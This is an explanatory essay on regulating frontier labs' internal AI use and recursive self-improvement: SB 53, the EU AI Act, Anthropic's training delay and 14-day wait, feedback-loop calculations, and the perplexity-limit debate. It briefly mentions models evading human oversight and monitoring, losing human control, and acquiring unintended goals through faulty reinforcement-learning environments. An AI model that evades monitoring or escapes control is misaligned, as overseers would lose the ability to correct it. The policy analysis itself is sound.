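California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI companies' internal use of their models. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal-use risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

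SB 53 does not make a company wait for approval, and three months is a long interval for a laboratory whose models are improving at twice their former pace. The definition of a frontier model may also be too narrow, because it excludes any model whose training does not pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, however capable the model is. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so some of the Claude models that McCandlish described might pass that threshold, but others might not.

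The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that apply when a company places a model on the EU market. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including loss of human control, and to consider whether the model could automate AI research. But their main safety report is due when the model goes on the market. The Act's preamble also says that using a model for purely internal processes doesn't normally count as placing it on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others. The wording doesn't clearly settle whether this covers a research agent that a laboratory never sells, since a regulator could argue that the agent is essential to building the next product.

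Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Under the first, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence.

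### Making the company the unit of regulation

Entity-based regulation applies to a company as a whole instead of to each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A regulator would select companies by a feature such as annual spending on AI research, then examine how they operate. Bank supervisors similarly check a bank's controls and reserves as well as its individual loans.

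In recursive improvement, better testing can speed up a laboratory's research without any change to its models. A regulator that examined models one at a time could miss this speedup, while one that examined the company could ask why it had happened.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what such an examination might involve, although METR had no legal powers. Under the risk assessment approach it published in October 2026, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in would also check its safety practices and report incidents. According to Amodei, this work has begun, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry.

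One objection to rules that act on the laboratory is that their scope is vague. Engineers can calculate whether a training run passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but no similar calculation can determine whether a company's safety practices are adequate. It is also unclear whether the laboratory includes a contractor that builds training environments or a subsidiary abroad. A spending threshold would miss a small company that stole a powerful model's weights, and could catch a large one whose AI only recommends films. A regulator could use spending to decide who has to report, and the reports to decide who faces further limits, but somebody would still have to judge what is safe enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers such contested judgments unavoidable, but prefers them to leaving the decision to companies.

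Assessing every version could also be a heavy burden. Suppose a laboratory puts an improved version of its model into internal use every week, and a full assessment takes three weeks. The laboratory would always have three assessments under way, and each version would be out of date before its assessment ended. Requiring a full assessment only after a substantial rise in capability would avoid most of this. Companies spending billions of dollars on research can afford the staff, so the main burden on them would be lost time.

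Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the details a supervisor most needs are often the ones competitors most want. Publishing them could also strengthen the feedback between laboratories. Evaluators can avoid this by reviewing the evidence in confidence, but the public then has to trust the evaluators. This is still true of METR, but it has the right to say which conclusions rest on redacted evidence, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

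### Which part of the loop each measure changes

A regulator has several measures to choose from, and they act on different parts of the feedback loop:

| Measure | Part of the loop it acts on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on compute for research or training | The baseline pace, and perhaps operational closure | Researchers find methods that need less compute |
| Required review of changes | Operational closure and feedback delay | Reviewers approve changes without understanding them |
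| Waiting period before research use | Feedback delay | The previous model is almost as useful |
| Postponing one training run | The delay in a single cycle | Research continues, so the later run uses better methods |
| Limits on sharing methods or weights | Transfer between laboratories | Employees change jobs, or thieves take the weights |
| Disclosure | None directly, but others can respond to what they learn | The company chooses what to count |
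| Evaluators inside the company | None directly, but they can check that the company follows the other rules | The company limits what they see or publish |

In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number doesn't depend on the feedback delay, so waiting periods can slow amplification but not stop it. A rule could stop it only by reducing the share of AI's gains that reaches later research, or by reducing the transfer of gains between laboratories.

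Required review could slow the laboratory down or speed it up. If reviewers reject many useful changes or leave them in a queue, fewer gains reach the next model. But good reviewers also catch faults that would have ruined a training run, which could raise operational closure and strengthen the loop. A regulator might still want review because it would make the successor safer, but shouldn't assume that it will slow the laboratory down.

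The effect of a compute limit depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If research output is a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally, halving the compute for experiments reduces output by about 29%. If compute is a strict bottleneck, the same cut halves output. A limit that also covered the chips running research agents would reduce AI labour too, so the laboratory couldn't make up the loss by running more agents.

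Lifland prefers limits on research compute to Amodei's idea of blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. The United States and China would lead it, and verification is central to the plan because they don't trust each other.

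### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law.

The first was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

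The second step was a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company describes this as an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could grow over time. He suggested that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

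In Burtsev's model, the fastest rate at which a small extra gain can grow is the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the feedback delay. If the delay is half a year, or 182.5 days, a 14-day wait makes it 196.5 days. The ratio of the new limit to the old one is

$$\frac{\ln R/196.5}{\ln R/182.5} = \frac{182.5}{196.5} \approx 0.93$$

The limit therefore falls by about 7%. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the shortest time in which an extra gain could double would rise from 694 days to 747.

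This calculation assumes that the wait doesn't change the reproduction number, that all the feedback comes through new models that wait the full 14 days, and that those 14 days are added to the existing delay. If Anthropic already spent two weeks testing each model before giving it to researchers, the rule might add no delay. The 7% applies to the maximum growth of an extra gain, so the laboratory's overall pace wouldn't necessarily fall by 7%.

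The same wait matters more when the feedback is faster:

| Feedback delay before the rule | Reduction with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| Three months | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| One month | 32% | 66% | 75% |

Amodei has compared the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The table supports that comparison, because a fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. He also expects the wait to stop the loop from accelerating out of control, which is harder to justify because a loop with a reproduction number above 1 would still amplify, only more slowly.

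The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much more detailed model of how AI might automate its own development. Lifland used it to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones, assuming that companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

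| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months later for 60–90 days | 126 days later |

Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In calculating the figures for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. All these estimates are very uncertain.

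The six-week training delay has an even smaller effect in this model. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay stops only pretraining, so researchers can keep looking for better methods in November and December. Using those methods in the run that starts in January makes up for much of the lost time.

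Amodei can still be right that the delay hurts Anthropic, because a competitor could gain six weeks on the company even if dangerous AI arrived only days later. The delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, which Lifland's figure doesn't measure. If Anthropic used the time to make its weights much harder to steal, a three-day postponement could be worthwhile. Evaluators inside the company could check whether it did.

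The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches the most dangerous levels. Even if each wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, under which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

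The wording also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and what counts as capabilities research. Staff could presumably use a new model to repair a computing cluster during the wait, even if the next training run depended on that cluster.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a tighter version. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply once any version in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid it by dividing a large improvement into many small ones. An auditor could make an exception if, for example, the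 company needed a corrected model to deal with one that was already causing harm.

annawang would let the company keep training while it waited. Blocking the next stage of training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. They could also save up better methods and use them all when the block ended.

Neither of Anthropic's steps binds its competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development across the field.

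### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Kaplan's reply

Such an effort would need a measure that every laboratory could use. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

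$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss, and lower values are better. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 50% every time would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. In late November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

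A perplexity limit would apply to a model whether or not the company released it, and however much AI had helped to build it. It would also account for efficiency gains that a compute limit misses. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

Developers would have little time to agree on a limit. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, which uses text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the recent rate, models would cross that range in about seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the earlier rate.

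Companies would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.75 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had used in training.

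On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and welcomed work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks, which *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes.

One problem with a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't reflect anything models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. The limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

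Companies could also easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

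These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add three: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measures the laboratory, so it could show that research had sped up even if no model had passed a limit. Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. For example, a regulator might lengthen the wait when a laboratory's research sped up.

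A laboratory's staff, chips and agents could keep working even under a limit that nobody could evade. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarises Anthropic's reply and notes that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they could use them all in the next training run.
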